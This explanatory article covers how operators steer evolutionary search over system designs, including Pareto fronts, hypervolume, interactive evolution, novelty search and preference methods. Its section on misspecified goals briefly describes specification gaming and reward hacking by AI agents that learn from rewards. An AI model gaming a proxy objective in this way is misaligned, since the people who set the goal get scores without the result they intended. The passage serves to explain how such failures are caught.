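# Human guidance of evolutionary search over system designs: how operators steer it and where it fails

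## How evolutionary search works and where an operator can act in it

Evolutionary search improves a design through repeated trial and selection. A computer generates many variants, scores each one, and makes the next batch mostly from the best scorers. Engineers use it for timetables, crew schedules, control systems and other problems where no known formula leads directly to a good answer. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* traces the idea to the 1950s. Researchers in the United States and Germany built three separate versions in the 1960s, which the field came to treat as forms of one technique only in the early 1990s. The method has since spread to systems that reconfigure themselves while in service, and to program evolution, in which a language model writes the variants.

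The operator, called the "decision maker" in the optimization literature, is the person who sets up the search. The search can then run unattended, but many systems let the operator step in later. The usual reason for allowing this, given by Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, is that a mathematical model always simplifies the real problem and the operator has knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a model for planning deliveries may include every distance and time window but not the fact that a particular street floods.

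### The loop

If an operator wants a web service to respond faster, a candidate is one configuration of that service, with a particular number of servers, amount of memory and cache size. The search keeps a set of candidates, called the population, which usually starts with random configurations. The operator can also add configurations that already work well to the starting population, although Eiben and Schoenauer warn that "no bias is better than a wrong bias."

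In the next step, evaluation, a piece of code called the evaluator runs each candidate and measures it. Suppose the population holds four configurations with delays of 100 milliseconds (A), 150 (B), 220 (C) and 180 (D). A fitness function turns each measurement into the score that selection will use; here, a lower delay means a higher fitness. Eiben and Schoenauer put evaluation at 99 percent of the computation in most real problems.

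Parent selection then picks the candidates that will breed. The most widely used method is the tournament, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. With draws of two, repeats allowed, A has a 7 in 16 chance of becoming the parent, B has 5 in 16, D has 3 in 16 and C has 1 in 16. C is the slowest configuration, but it deliberately keeps a small chance because a search that breeds only from its current best candidates can get stuck near a mediocre design.

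Variation makes new candidates from the parents. Mutation changes one parent at random, for instance by adding a server to A. Recombination, or crossover, mixes two parents, so a child might take its server count from A and its cache size from B. Many children are no better than their parents, and some are much worse.

The evaluator scores the children, and replacement cuts the enlarged group back to its normal size. In one common scheme, parents and children compete together and the best four survive, so the best score can never fall. In another, the children replace all the parents, so a good configuration can disappear. One pass through these steps is a generation. The loop repeats until it reaches a known target, uses up its computing budget or goes a set time without improvement.

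Selection reduces the population's diversity and variation increases it, and the balance is easily upset. If selection is too strong, the candidates crowd into a small region of the possible designs, which researchers call premature convergence, and the operator wastes evaluations on near-copies. Chance also affects almost every step. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and describe a typical experiment as more than 15 independent runs, with averages and standard deviations. It is hard to do that many runs when each one needs a person's attention.

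The search loop doesn't need a theory of why one configuration is faster than another. As the textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* explains, selection uses only the fitness values and works the same way whatever the candidates are. *GUIDE* (2007), which describes a graphical interface for such algorithms, accordingly divides them into a problem-specific part, made up of the representation, variation methods and fitness function, and an "evolution engine" that selects and replaces candidates. The engine can handle anything that has a fitness, so the same code can evolve server configurations or aircraft parts.

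This generality has a drawback. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. If the operator cares about something the score leaves out, selection cannot favor it.

### Several objectives at once

Most operators care about more than one thing. Suppose the operator of the web service also wants to keep running costs low, and the four configurations have these delays and hourly costs: A (100 ms, $40), B (150 ms, $25), C (220 ms, $15) and D (180 ms, $30). A is the fastest and C is the cheapest, so no configuration is best on both.

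B *dominates* D because it is both faster and cheaper, so there is no reason to choose D on these two objectives. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines dominance for objectives that the search tries to lower: a candidate with values *y* dominates one with values *z* if *yᵢ* ≤ *zᵢ* on every objective *i* and *yⱼ* < *zⱼ* on at least one objective *j*. No configuration dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Going from A to B saves $15 an hour but adds 50 ms, and going from B to C saves another $10 but adds 70 ms. In a real search, the true front over all possible configurations is unknown, and the population only approximates it.

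Dominance is convenient because an operator can apply it without deciding how much a millisecond is worth, but choosing among A, B and C requires that decision. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three times when the operator can make it: before the run, after the run with the front in view, or at several points during the run. The last is called interactive search.

A search that returns a whole front needs a measure of how good the front is, and the usual one is hypervolume. Plot the configurations on a chart with delay on one axis and cost on the other, and choose a corner that is worse than all of them, say 250 ms and $50. Each configuration covers the rectangle between itself and that corner. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, write it as

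*H*(*S*) = Λ( ⋃ [*p*, *r*] ), over all *p* in *S* with *p* ≤ *r*,

where *S* is the set of candidates, *r* is the corner, [*p*, *r*] is the box between a candidate and the corner, and Λ stands for area, or for volume when there are three objectives or more.

For the web service, the sum has three strips. From 100 to 150 ms, only A covers anything, and the strip is 50 wide and 10 high. From 150 to 220 ms, B's rectangle is the tallest, so the strip is 70 by 25. From 220 to 250 ms, C's is the tallest, so the strip is 30 by 35. The total is 500 + 1,750 + 1,050 = 3,300. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's.

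Hypervolume is popular largely because it is Pareto compliant, meaning that if one set of candidates is at least as good as another, and the reverse is not true, the first set always gets the better value. When Guerreiro and colleagues wrote, only hypervolume and measures built on it had this property. *R2 v2* (2024) has since introduced another measure that has it, for problems with two objectives. Guerreiro and colleagues name computing time as hypervolume's main drawback, because it limits how many objectives a search can handle this way.

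Choosing the corner is a subtler problem. A common rule places it slightly beyond the worst values on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) adds a tenth of the range on each objective, which puts the corner for A, B and C at 232 ms and $42.50. The table shows the area that each configuration alone contributes under this rule and under two looser choices.

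| Configuration | Corner at 232 ms, $42.50 | Corner at 250 ms, $50 | Corner at 400 ms, $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 ms, $40) | 125 | 500 | 500 |
| B (150 ms, $25) | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| C (220 ms, $15) | 120 | 300 | 1,800 |
| D (180 ms, $30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypervolume of the whole set | 1,680 | 3,300 | 8,550 |

C goes from the least valuable member of the front to the most valuable, though nothing about C has changed. *R2 v2* explains that, in general, a distant corner gives more weight to the ends of the front, while a close one excludes every candidate beyond it. An operator who would never accept more than 160 ms has no use for C, so guidance that pulls the search toward fast configurations could lower the hypervolume and still leave that operator better off.

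Papers usually call the corner a "reference point," but the same phrase can also mean the values an operator would like each objective to reach, such as 120 ms and $30. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) uses "HV-reference point" for the corner to distinguish the two.

### Where an operator can act

A person can step into the loop at seven points.

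| Point of action | Example for the web service | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Add energy use as a third objective | Whole search |
| Constraints | Rule out delays above 200 ms | Whole search |
| Weights | Treat $1 an hour as worth 5 ms | Whole search |
| Individual candidates | Save B, or bar D from breeding | One candidate, then its descendants |
| Variation | Ask for a version of B with a larger cache | One candidate; the whole search if the operator changes a general setting |
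| Pace | Pause every 20 generations for review | Whole search |
| Stopping | End the run and put B into service | Whole search |

In *A Systematic Review of Interaction in Search-Based Software Engineering*, Ramírez, Romero and Simons (2017) distinguish between changing the problem and changing how the search works through it. An operator changes the problem by altering the goal, constraints or weights, and changes the search by picking candidates or adjusting variation. The distinction matters when the goal is wrong, because a better search does not correct it.

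Changing a single weight can change which design wins. Suppose the score is delay plus *w* times cost and the lowest score wins, so *w* is the number of milliseconds of added delay the operator would accept to save a dollar an hour. At *w* = 1, A wins with 140. At *w* = 5, B wins with 275, against 295 for C and 300 for A. At *w* = 10, C wins with 370. The winner changes at about *w* = 3.3 and again at *w* = 7, and an operator who has never thought in these terms may not know whether their own preference is above or below 7.

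Constraints are blunter, since a limit of 200 ms makes C unacceptable however cheap it is. Emmerich and Deutz explain that evolutionary searches commonly enforce such limits through penalties, which worsen a candidate's objective values in proportion to the violation. C, at 20 ms over the limit, would be penalized less than a configuration 100 ms over, and the search could still move from it toward acceptable designs.

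An operator can score, select, compare or hand-edit individual candidates. Liu and colleagues also recommend letting the operator lock the parts of a solution that are already satisfactory while the algorithm reworks the rest. Acting on one candidate usually affects others too. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), an engineer can save a promising design to an archive, which guarantees it a place in the final results and makes it eligible to become a parent more often. A few saved designs can therefore make the rest of the population more like them, which risks premature convergence, as any strong selection does.

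Ramírez and colleagues also distinguish feedback that stays fixed for the entire run from feedback that the operator can later revise or withdraw. An operator who learns what is possible only by watching the search will want feedback that can be changed.

In a classical search, variation is random, and the operator influences it mostly through settings such as the mutation rate. When a language model produces the variants, the operator can also give it written advice. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the operator choose a parent program and write a suggestion, then inserts the suggestion into the model's prompt for the next variant.

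The number and timing of interruptions determine how much of the operator's attention the search takes, and when. The software-architecture system lets the engineer choose the number of interruptions, to limit fatigue, and then spaces them by rule. The first comes after a third of the generations, so that there is a rough front to look at, and the last comes with a sixth remaining, so that the engineer's decisions have time to spread. In a run of 300 generations, the engineer would not be interrupted during the first 100 or the last 50. An automatic rule usually stops the search, but the operator can overrule it, and somebody has to choose which design on the front to use.

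### When the written goal is wrong

Misspecification is a gap between the written goal and the intended one. It arises easily because operators often have to use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, average delay may stand in for user satisfaction.

Gaming means scoring well on the written goal without achieving the intended one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which covers AI agents that learn from rewards, attributes it to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) formally defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true objective.

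A fifth configuration, E, might answer every request with an error page, taking 20 ms and costing $10 an hour. E would dominate A, B and C, become the entire Pareto front, and raise the hypervolume from 3,300 to 9,200, measured from the corner at 250 ms and $50. A constraint on failed requests would remove E, but an operator who watches only the scores would have no reason to add one.

There are therefore two questions to ask of any method of steering: whether it improves the results compared with leaving the search alone, and whether it catches a wrong goal. Evidence of improvement does not settle whether the method catches a wrong goal, because E would count as a success in an experiment that measures improvement by the written objectives.

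## People choosing candidates by eye, from the 1980s to the 2010s

In the earliest interactive searches, a person chose candidates by eye, without a fitness function. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a book about natural selection, the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that breeds "biomorphs," branching figures grown from simple mathematical rules. Nine numbers act as genes and fix the details of each figure, according to the London Review of Books' review of the book. The program produces a set of slightly mutated offspring, the operator picks one, and that figure becomes the parent of the next generation.

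Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, applied the same idea to plants, textures and animations. The plants grew from 21 parameters. Sims compares such a program to an array of knobs, where adding more knobs makes it harder to predict what turning one will do. A person can look at 20 plants and choose the best one without having to make that prediction. The program copied the chosen plant's parameters into each child, typically giving each parameter a 20 percent chance of changing at random, so a child differed from its parent in about four of the 21.

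For textures, each candidate was a formula that computed the color of each point in the picture from its coordinates *x* and *y*. A mutation could turn the absolute value of *x* into the cosine of *x*, or replace *x* with *x* times 0.3. Because formulas could grow, the search could reach pictures that no fixed list of parameters would have covered. Sims kept populations between 20 and 40, while automated searches typically used 100 to 1,000 or more. He let the user choose only one or two parents per generation.

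An operator who chooses candidates by eye doesn't write down a goal, so there is no written goal to misspecify, but the operator can judge only what the screen shows. In the web service example, configuration E answers every request with an error page. An operator who saw the returned pages would reject it, but one who saw only a chart of delays and costs would probably choose it.

### Fatigue and its remedies

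By 2001 the method had spread well beyond art. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on subjects that included fitting hearing aids, composing music and searching image databases. Takagi defines the method as evolutionary search "whose fitness function is replaced by a human user." In one of the surveyed experiments, people lit a computer-generated figure with three lights to create a particular impression, either by setting the lights by hand or by choosing among evolved versions. The evolutionary search significantly helped people with little or no lighting experience, but not experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted and could set it directly.

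Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem and puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. With 20 candidates in each of 20 generations, a user has to make 400 judgments, which takes over an hour at ten seconds each. Each automated search in a maze experiment described below could use up to 250,000 evaluations, which would take a person 29 days without a break at the same pace. Sounds and films are especially tiring to judge because the user often has to play them one at a time and compare each with a memory of the others.

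The simplest way to reduce user fatigue is to keep the population small and the run short. These limits do less harm in subjective tasks than in most others, because users can't tell very similar results apart and the search only needs to reach a broad area of good designs, not a single best point. Coarser rating scales also help by making each judgment easier. Nobody can reliably distinguish 62 points from 63 on a scale of 100, and trying to is tiring. Takagi reports that a scale of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue in tests with people. Coarser ratings make the search less precise, but in simulations the loss became significant only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most users would have stopped.

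Another remedy is to have the user judge a sample and let the computer estimate the rest. In one system that Takagi describes, the computer generates 200 candidates, estimates how the user would rate each one from its distance to candidates the user has already rated, and shows only the best 10. Over 20 generations, the user would judge 200 candidates while the search covered 4,000.

This works only if candidates with similar parameters look similar to the user, and often they don't. In a drawing of a face, the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression far more than the hair and nose, but a simple distance between parameters gives them all equal weight. Ratings also depend on what else is on the screen, so a 4 in the second generation may not mean the same as a 4 in the fifteenth. The results were therefore mixed. Arranging candidates on the screen by their predicted ratings worked well in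 simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people.

A learned model can go further and rate candidates in the user's place over many generations. In *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Pei and Takagi (2018) identify a shortage of training data as the main difficulty. A short session may end before the user has given enough ratings to train a neural network. They describe a workaround that stores models of earlier users, compares their outputs with the new user's first ratings, and uses the closest match until the new user's own model is trained.

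More data doesn't help if the user's taste has changed in the meantime. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) found in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* that preferences change easily during interaction. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space* (2023) warns that a learned model may adapt slowly to what the user is choosing now. The search may also find candidates that the model rates highly but the user would not.

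Some systems combine the user's ratings with estimates of the user's preferences. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes a program that evolves charts of a large data set. The user rates charts from one to five, and the program also infers which visual patterns the user tends to rate highly. The ratings and the inferred preferences count equally by default, but the user can change the balance at any time, for instance when the inferred preferences seem wrong.

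Many people can also share the work. *Picbreeder*, discussed below, did this with volunteers, and *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* did it through online markets for small tasks. People's effort achieved more when they started from a varied set of images generated using an automatic measure of aesthetics.

Users can also make fewer judgments if they control part of the search directly. In a system for composing a suspect's face, which Takagi also covers, users could lock a feature that already looked right so that mutation and crossover would not change it. Each step took 30 percent longer, but the whole search took less time and produced faces significantly closer to the target.

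### Letting users choose the variation as well

*Hyperinteractive Evolutionary Computation* (Bush and Sayama, 2011) tested giving the user control of the rest of the evolutionary loop as well as selection. The candidates were swarms of moving particles that form patterns on a screen. In the conventional version of the program, the user picked one or two swarms, and the program bred the next generation from them and discarded the rest. In the new version, the user could mutate, mix, copy, edit or delete any swarm at any time, or add a random one, and every swarm stayed until the user removed it.

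In the first experiment, each participant spent five minutes with each version, trying to make an "interesting and lifelike" design, and then rated both versions on five-point scales. The paper lists 21 participants, but the groups it reports by order of use add up to 19. The median rating for control rose from 3 with the conventional version to 5 with the new one, and the medians for fun and overall satisfaction both rose from 4 to 5. All three differences were statistically significant. Bush and Sayama had expected the more complex interface to be more tiring, but they found no significant difference in fatigue. Participants' ratings of their own final designs also did not differ significantly between the two versions.

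The second experiment measured design quality with new participants, 21 students working in groups of three. Each of the seven groups had ten minutes to make a design with the conventional version. The students then changed groups and repeated the task three times with the new version, in some cases with mixing, mutation or both switched off. Every student then rated all 28 designs from 0 to 10. Designs from the full new version scored significantly higher than those from the conventional one, and also scored higher than those made with both mixing and mutation switched off.

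The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on satisfaction. Every group used the conventional version first, so the later designs also benefited from practice, as Bush and Sayama acknowledge. The statistical test used 588 separate ratings, but these covered only seven designs from the conventional version and six from the full new one, so it probably overstates the certainty. Because different people took part in the two experiments, the results can't show whether the more satisfied users made the better designs.

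Giving the user more control also makes the search depend more on the user. In a third experiment, Bush and Sayama told some groups to be critical and improve existing designs gradually. Mutation made up 53 percent of these groups' actions, compared with 22 percent for groups without that instruction. The experiment didn't measure whose designs were better. Bush and Sayama suggest using the conventional version when results must be consistent whatever the user's skill. They also warn that users of the new version may let the population grow until it is hard to manage.

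### When the score leads to a dead end

An automatic score saves human attention, but it can mislead a search even when it describes the goal correctly. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its fitness is its closeness to the exit. Selection then favors a robot stuck in a dead end, separated from the exit by a wall, over one that has turned away from the exit to go around the wall, even though the second robot's descendants are more likely to get out. Researchers call such an objective deceptive.

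Deception is different from misspecification. The operator does want the robot to reach the exit, and a robot that did so would deserve the top score. But a score that measures closeness to the goal can penalize the intermediate designs, often called stepping stones, that a search has to pass through to get there.

Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, became the main evidence that people can find useful intermediate designs ("stepping stones") that selection by score would miss. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, bred new ones from them, and published the results. Other visitors could continue from any published image, so a line of descent could last many more generations than one person would have the patience to breed. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years, more than 1,000 users had produced almost 10,000 images. Each image came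 from a small network of mathematical functions that calculated the brightness of every point, and mutations could add functions and connections.

One of the best-known images looks like a skull. It took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors included shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users picked those shapes because they liked them, without trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether an automated search could find such images again if someone told it what to look for. They took six Picbreeder images as targets and ran the site's own algorithm toward each one 20 times, with a fitness function in place of the human chooser. The function compared the candidate and the target on the brightness of each point and on the change in brightness between neighboring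 points. For a candidate value *c* and a target value *t*, the difference was

*d* = 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|),

and fitness was 1 minus the square of the average difference. A run succeeded if it reached a fitness above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in re-evolved network | Connections in original |
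|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

A lack of computing did not cause the failures. Each run could produce 4.5 million images (150 candidates for 30,000 generations), compared with about 1,100 in 74 generations of 15. The fitness function also provided some guidance. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest target and evolved only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a more accurate comparison would have made matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter measure of resemblance would be even more likely to reject them.

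Even the runs that successfully re-evolved the crescent produced networks with almost four times as many connections as the original, because the search had matched the target piece by piece instead of finding a simple underlying structure. Such networks are probably poorer starting points for further evolution.

Picbreeder's users produced thousands of images, and the researchers picked six of them afterwards. No user had to produce a skull, so the results don't show that people are better than a computer at reaching a chosen target. Woolley and Stanley call evolving the skull again from scratch "virtually impossible" even for a person, and note that visitors who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find the site frustrating. Users could change direction whenever something interesting appeared, which an engineer with a fixed requirement is less free to do.

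### Human choice with novelty search

The maze is a fairer test because the goal is fixed in advance. It was already a standard test for novelty search, an automated method that avoids deception by ignoring the goal and rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze, a robot's behavior is the place where it ends up. Its novelty is the average distance from that place to the *k* nearest places where other robots ended:

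*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*), for *i* from 1 to *k*,

where *μᵢ* is the *i*th nearest neighbor of *x*. With *k* = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbors are 2, 3 and 4 units away scores 3, while one that stops in an empty corner, 30, 40 and 50 units from its neighbors, scores 40. The second robot is more likely to become a parent, even if it is farther from the exit. An archive of past behaviors keeps the search from going back over old ground. Novelty search can still get lost when there are very many ways to behave differently and most of them are useless.

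Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, combined novelty search with human choice, reasoning that a person could provide the direction it lacked while the computer did the tiring exploration. The user saw the paths of 12 robots through the maze, selected promising ones, and chose what to do with them. "Step" bred one ordinary generation, "Novelty" ran a short novelty search starting from the selected robots, and "Optimize" ran a conventional search that rewarded closeness to the exit. Six users each evolved five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one, for 30 runs per maze. The table gives the average number of robots each method evaluated before one reached the exit.

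| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Automated score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Automated score for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The combination needed about 30 percent as many evaluations as novelty search alone on the medium maze and about 22 percent as many on the hard one. It also took less time, about five minutes on the medium maze and seven on the hard one, including the time the person spent thinking. Users made about 30 choices per run, while those without the Novelty button averaged 149 on the medium maze and 1,180 on the hard one, and generally could not finish in one sitting.

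Woolley and Stanley argue that people helped by noticing cues that are hard to write into a score. For example, a path that doubles back before returning to the correct route may be a bad sign, even if it ends close to the exit. Their plots of where the robots stopped are consistent with this: in human-led runs, few robots stopped in the dead ends, while others clustered tightly at the junctions, where users were apparently looking for a robot that could turn the corner. A person can also change what counts as promising partway through a run, which a fixed score doesn't allow.

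But all six users already knew novelty search and evolutionary algorithms, so the results describe what specialists can do. The 30 runs on each maze are also not independent, since each person did five and may have improved with practice.

Some of the full system's advantage over the automated searches and the version without novelty search could also come from smaller mutations. Its Step and Optimize buttons changed the strengths of the robot's neural connections using a mutation setting of 0.1, which the paper describes as a way to fine-tune behavior. The automated searches used 0.8, as did the Step button in the version without novelty search. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from that of the person or the Novelty button.

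The human-led search may have done better because the users could see the way out of the maze. To test this, Woolley and Stanley gave an automated search the same information by rewarding robots for passing a series of points along the correct route. This search did no better than novelty search on the medium maze and somewhat better on the hard one, but on both it needed more than three times as many evaluations as the human-led search. They add that someone who knows the route may still not know which robots will have successful descendants.

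This answers part of the objection. Knowing the route alone was not enough, but the users could also compare it with a drawing of everything each robot had done. Many engineering problems have no such picture. The operator of the web service would see mostly delays and costs, which the search can already use. Woolley and Stanley expect human insight to help with some other tasks, such as evolving a walking robot, where a person can see that a leg movement is promising even though the robot falls over. They acknowledge that only further experiments can settle this.

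## Stating trade-offs and constraints while the search runs

An operator who sees only delays and costs can still guide a search by stating how much delay a dollar is worth, which values would be good enough, what they would refuse, or which of two configurations they prefer. In the early 1970s, before evolutionary methods for several objectives existed, researchers in decision analysis built the first programs that took in such statements between rounds of computing. *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* (2022), a review of both fields, describes how researchers in the two began working together in 2004.

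### Before, after or during the search

An operator who states preferences before the search has to guess what is possible. In goal programming, which dates from the 1950s, the operator sets a target for each objective, and the program finds the solution with the smallest weighted deviation from the targets. In the original method, the operator could not revise the targets. According to the review, slight errors at this stage may lead to an entirely different solution.

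Operators who wait until the search has finished to state their trade-offs don't have to guess them, but they must choose from the whole Pareto front, which grows quickly with the number of objectives. A search would need 10 billion points to cover the front for ten objectives with ten levels each, according to the review's estimate. Having many objectives also makes it harder for selection to rank candidates, because almost no candidate dominates another.

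In an interactive search, the operator decides gradually over the run. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, distinguish a learning phase, in which the operator finds out what is available, from a decision phase, in which the operator refines a choice within one region. An operator who starts by asking for 100 ms at $15 an hour will learn that the front has nothing close to that, and may decide that 150 ms would do.

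The argument is sensible, but researchers have rarely tested it directly. Afsar and colleagues found 48 experiments on interactive methods in 45 papers. Of these, 24 demonstrated a single method and 21 compared interactive methods with one another. Only three compared an interactive method with choosing from a finished front.

### Weights, and what sliders cannot reach

The simplest way to state a trade-off is to give each objective a weight, as in the earlier score of delay plus *w* times cost. In general, the search minimizes Σ *wₖfₖ*, where *fₖ* is a candidate's value on objective *k* and *wₖ* is that objective's weight. Operators can set each weight with a slider, as in a tool for software testers discussed in the next section.

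A weight is an exchange rate, so it depends on the units. If someone switches the cost figures from dollars to cents without adjusting the weights, cost counts a hundred times as much. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* that even the weights in a simple sum are hard to interpret.

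Sliders also have a limit that setting them carefully cannot overcome. The web service's front consisted of A (100 ms, $40), B (150 ms, $25) and C (220 ms, $15), and B dominated D (180 ms, $30). Suppose the search had found F (150 ms, $31) instead of B. F would be on the front, because the only faster configuration costs more and the cheaper ones are slower. D would also be on the front, because B would not be there to dominate it.

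With the score delay + *w* × cost, F beats A only if *w* is above 5.6 and beats C only if *w* is below 4.4, so F never wins. As the operator moves the slider up from zero, the winner changes directly from A to C at *w* = 4.8, and D never wins either. If the operator needs a delay below 160 ms and a cost below $35, F is the only acceptable configuration, but they can't find it by moving the slider.

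A chart of delay against cost shows why. The weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the selected configuration is the first one the line touches as it moves up from the lower left corner. B sticks out toward that corner, so some line touches it first. F lies slightly above the line from A to C, which crosses 150 ms at a cost of about $29.60, so every such line touches another configuration before F. Finer sliders would not help because the problem comes from adding the objectives up.

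Stating a range of weights helps somewhat. In one method the review describes, the operator gives the largest acceptable trade-off in each direction, so a dollar might be worth 4 to 6 ms. The search scores each configuration at both ends of the range and treats it as dominated only if another is at least as good at both ends and better at one or both.

| Configuration | Score at 4 ms per dollar | Score at 6 ms per dollar |
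|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 340 |
| F | 274 | 336 |
| C | 280 | 310 |
| D | 300 | 360 |

F survives because A beats it only at one end and C only at the other. D drops out because F beats it at both ends. The operator still has to pick F from the remaining three, but can at least see it as an option.

### Reference points

A reference point lets the operator state a destination instead of an exchange rate. The method, which Andrzej Wierzbicki published in 1980, asks for the value the operator would like each objective to reach. The search then looks for the candidate with the lowest value of the achievement function

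*s* = maxₖ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *zₖ*),

where *zₖ* is the desired value for objective *k* and *wₖ* puts the objectives on a common scale. The function ignores everything except the worst shortfall. If 100 ms of delay counts as much as $20 of cost, the weights are 1/100 and 1/20, and the original configurations score as follows.

| Configuration | Reference point 140 ms, $20 | Reference point 200 ms, $12 |
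|---|---|---|
| A (100 ms, $40) | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| B (150 ms, $25) | **0.25** | 0.65 |
| C (220 ms, $15) | 0.80 | **0.20** |
| D (180 ms, $30) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first reference point selects B. B misses the delay target by 10 ms (0.10) and the cost target by $5 (0.25), so its score is 0.25. The second reference point selects C. No configuration fully meets either reference point, but the method works whether or not the targets are achievable.

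Reference points can also select a configuration in a dent in the front. With F in place of B and a reference point of 140 ms and $25, F scores 0.30, D 0.40, A 0.75 and C 0.80, so F wins. Every configuration on the front has a reference point that selects it. With the reference point exactly at F, for example, F scores zero. Another configuration could score zero or less only if it were at least as good as F on both objectives, and then F would not be on the front unless the two had identical values.

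Scoring by the worst shortfall alone can produce ties. A configuration at 160 ms and $25 would tie with B at 0.25 against the first reference point, although B dominates it. Wierzbicki's full formula therefore adds a very small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls, which puts B ahead.

The scales still act as weights, however. If the program's designer had made $5 rather than $20 equal to 100 ms, the reference point of 140 ms and $20 would give B a score of 1.00 and C a score of 0.80, and C would win. The operator would have asked for the same thing but received a much slower service, and would not see the designer's choice if the interface hid the scales.

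Moving a reference point becomes harder as objectives are added. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, point out that there are then many directions to move it, especially if the operator's trade-offs vary from one part of the front to another. Some methods therefore let the operator request changes to the current design instead. In Pareto Race (1988), the operator drives along the front as if in a car, pressing a number key to improve the corresponding objective and using an accelerator, gears and brakes. In NIMBUS, the operator specifies which objectives should improve, which should improve up to a stated level, which are fine as they are, which may get worse down to a stated limit, and which may change freely. At B, an operator might ask for cost to fall to $20 and let delay rise to 190 ms. NIMBUS accepts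 a request only if at least one objective may get worse, so the operator has to acknowledge a trade-off.

### Comparing pairs of candidates

Choosing between two configurations is easier than giving numbers, and the program can work out the numbers from the choices. It fits a value function, a formula that gives preferred candidates a higher value. The standard approach chooses the function *V* that makes *ε* as large as possible, subject to

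*V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*) ≥ *ε* for every pair in which the operator preferred *x* to *y*.

Suppose the operator prefers B to A and B to C, and the program models these preferences with the weighted score used earlier, where lower is better. B beats A by 15*w* − 50 and beats C by 70 − 10*w*. The smaller margin is largest at *w* = 4.8, where both equal 22. Two easy answers therefore give an exchange rate of 4.8, which the operator might never have been able to state directly.

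With F in place of B, the same two answers would be impossible to fit. An operator who prefers F to both A and C is perfectly consistent, but a program limited to weighted sums would find that the answers contradict each other. A more flexible function solves this. The review describes one that multiplies two terms, for objectives that the search tries to raise:

*V* = (*f₁* + *k₁f₂* + *l₁*)(*f₂* + *k₂f₁* + *l₂*),

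where the program fits the four constants. Delay and cost enter as negative numbers. With *k₁* and *k₂* at zero, *l₁* at 250 and *l₂* at 50, F has a value of 1,900, A 1,500 and C 1,050. The review advises against very complex functions all the same, since simple ones often describe preferences well enough within one region of the front.

Flexible functions are also harder for the operator to check. Quadt and colleagues instead fit a decision tree, which divides the candidates by simple thresholds. To choose a threshold, their program scores each compared pair +1 if the winner is above the threshold and the loser below it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both are on the same side. It then picks the threshold whose average score is furthest from zero.

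If the operator prefers A, B and D to C, and B to A, a threshold of 200 ms separates three of the four pairs, so it scores 0.75. A second threshold, at $35, separates B from A. The resulting tree ranks configurations under both thresholds first, those under 200 ms but over $35 next, and those over 200 ms last.

A threshold of $20 would also score 0.75, because C is both the slowest configuration and the cheapest. A tree that used this threshold would rank every configuration under $20 last, although no operator wants to pay more for its own sake. Someone reading the tree could spot the mistake and correct it by comparing another pair. It would be much harder to find in a neural network.

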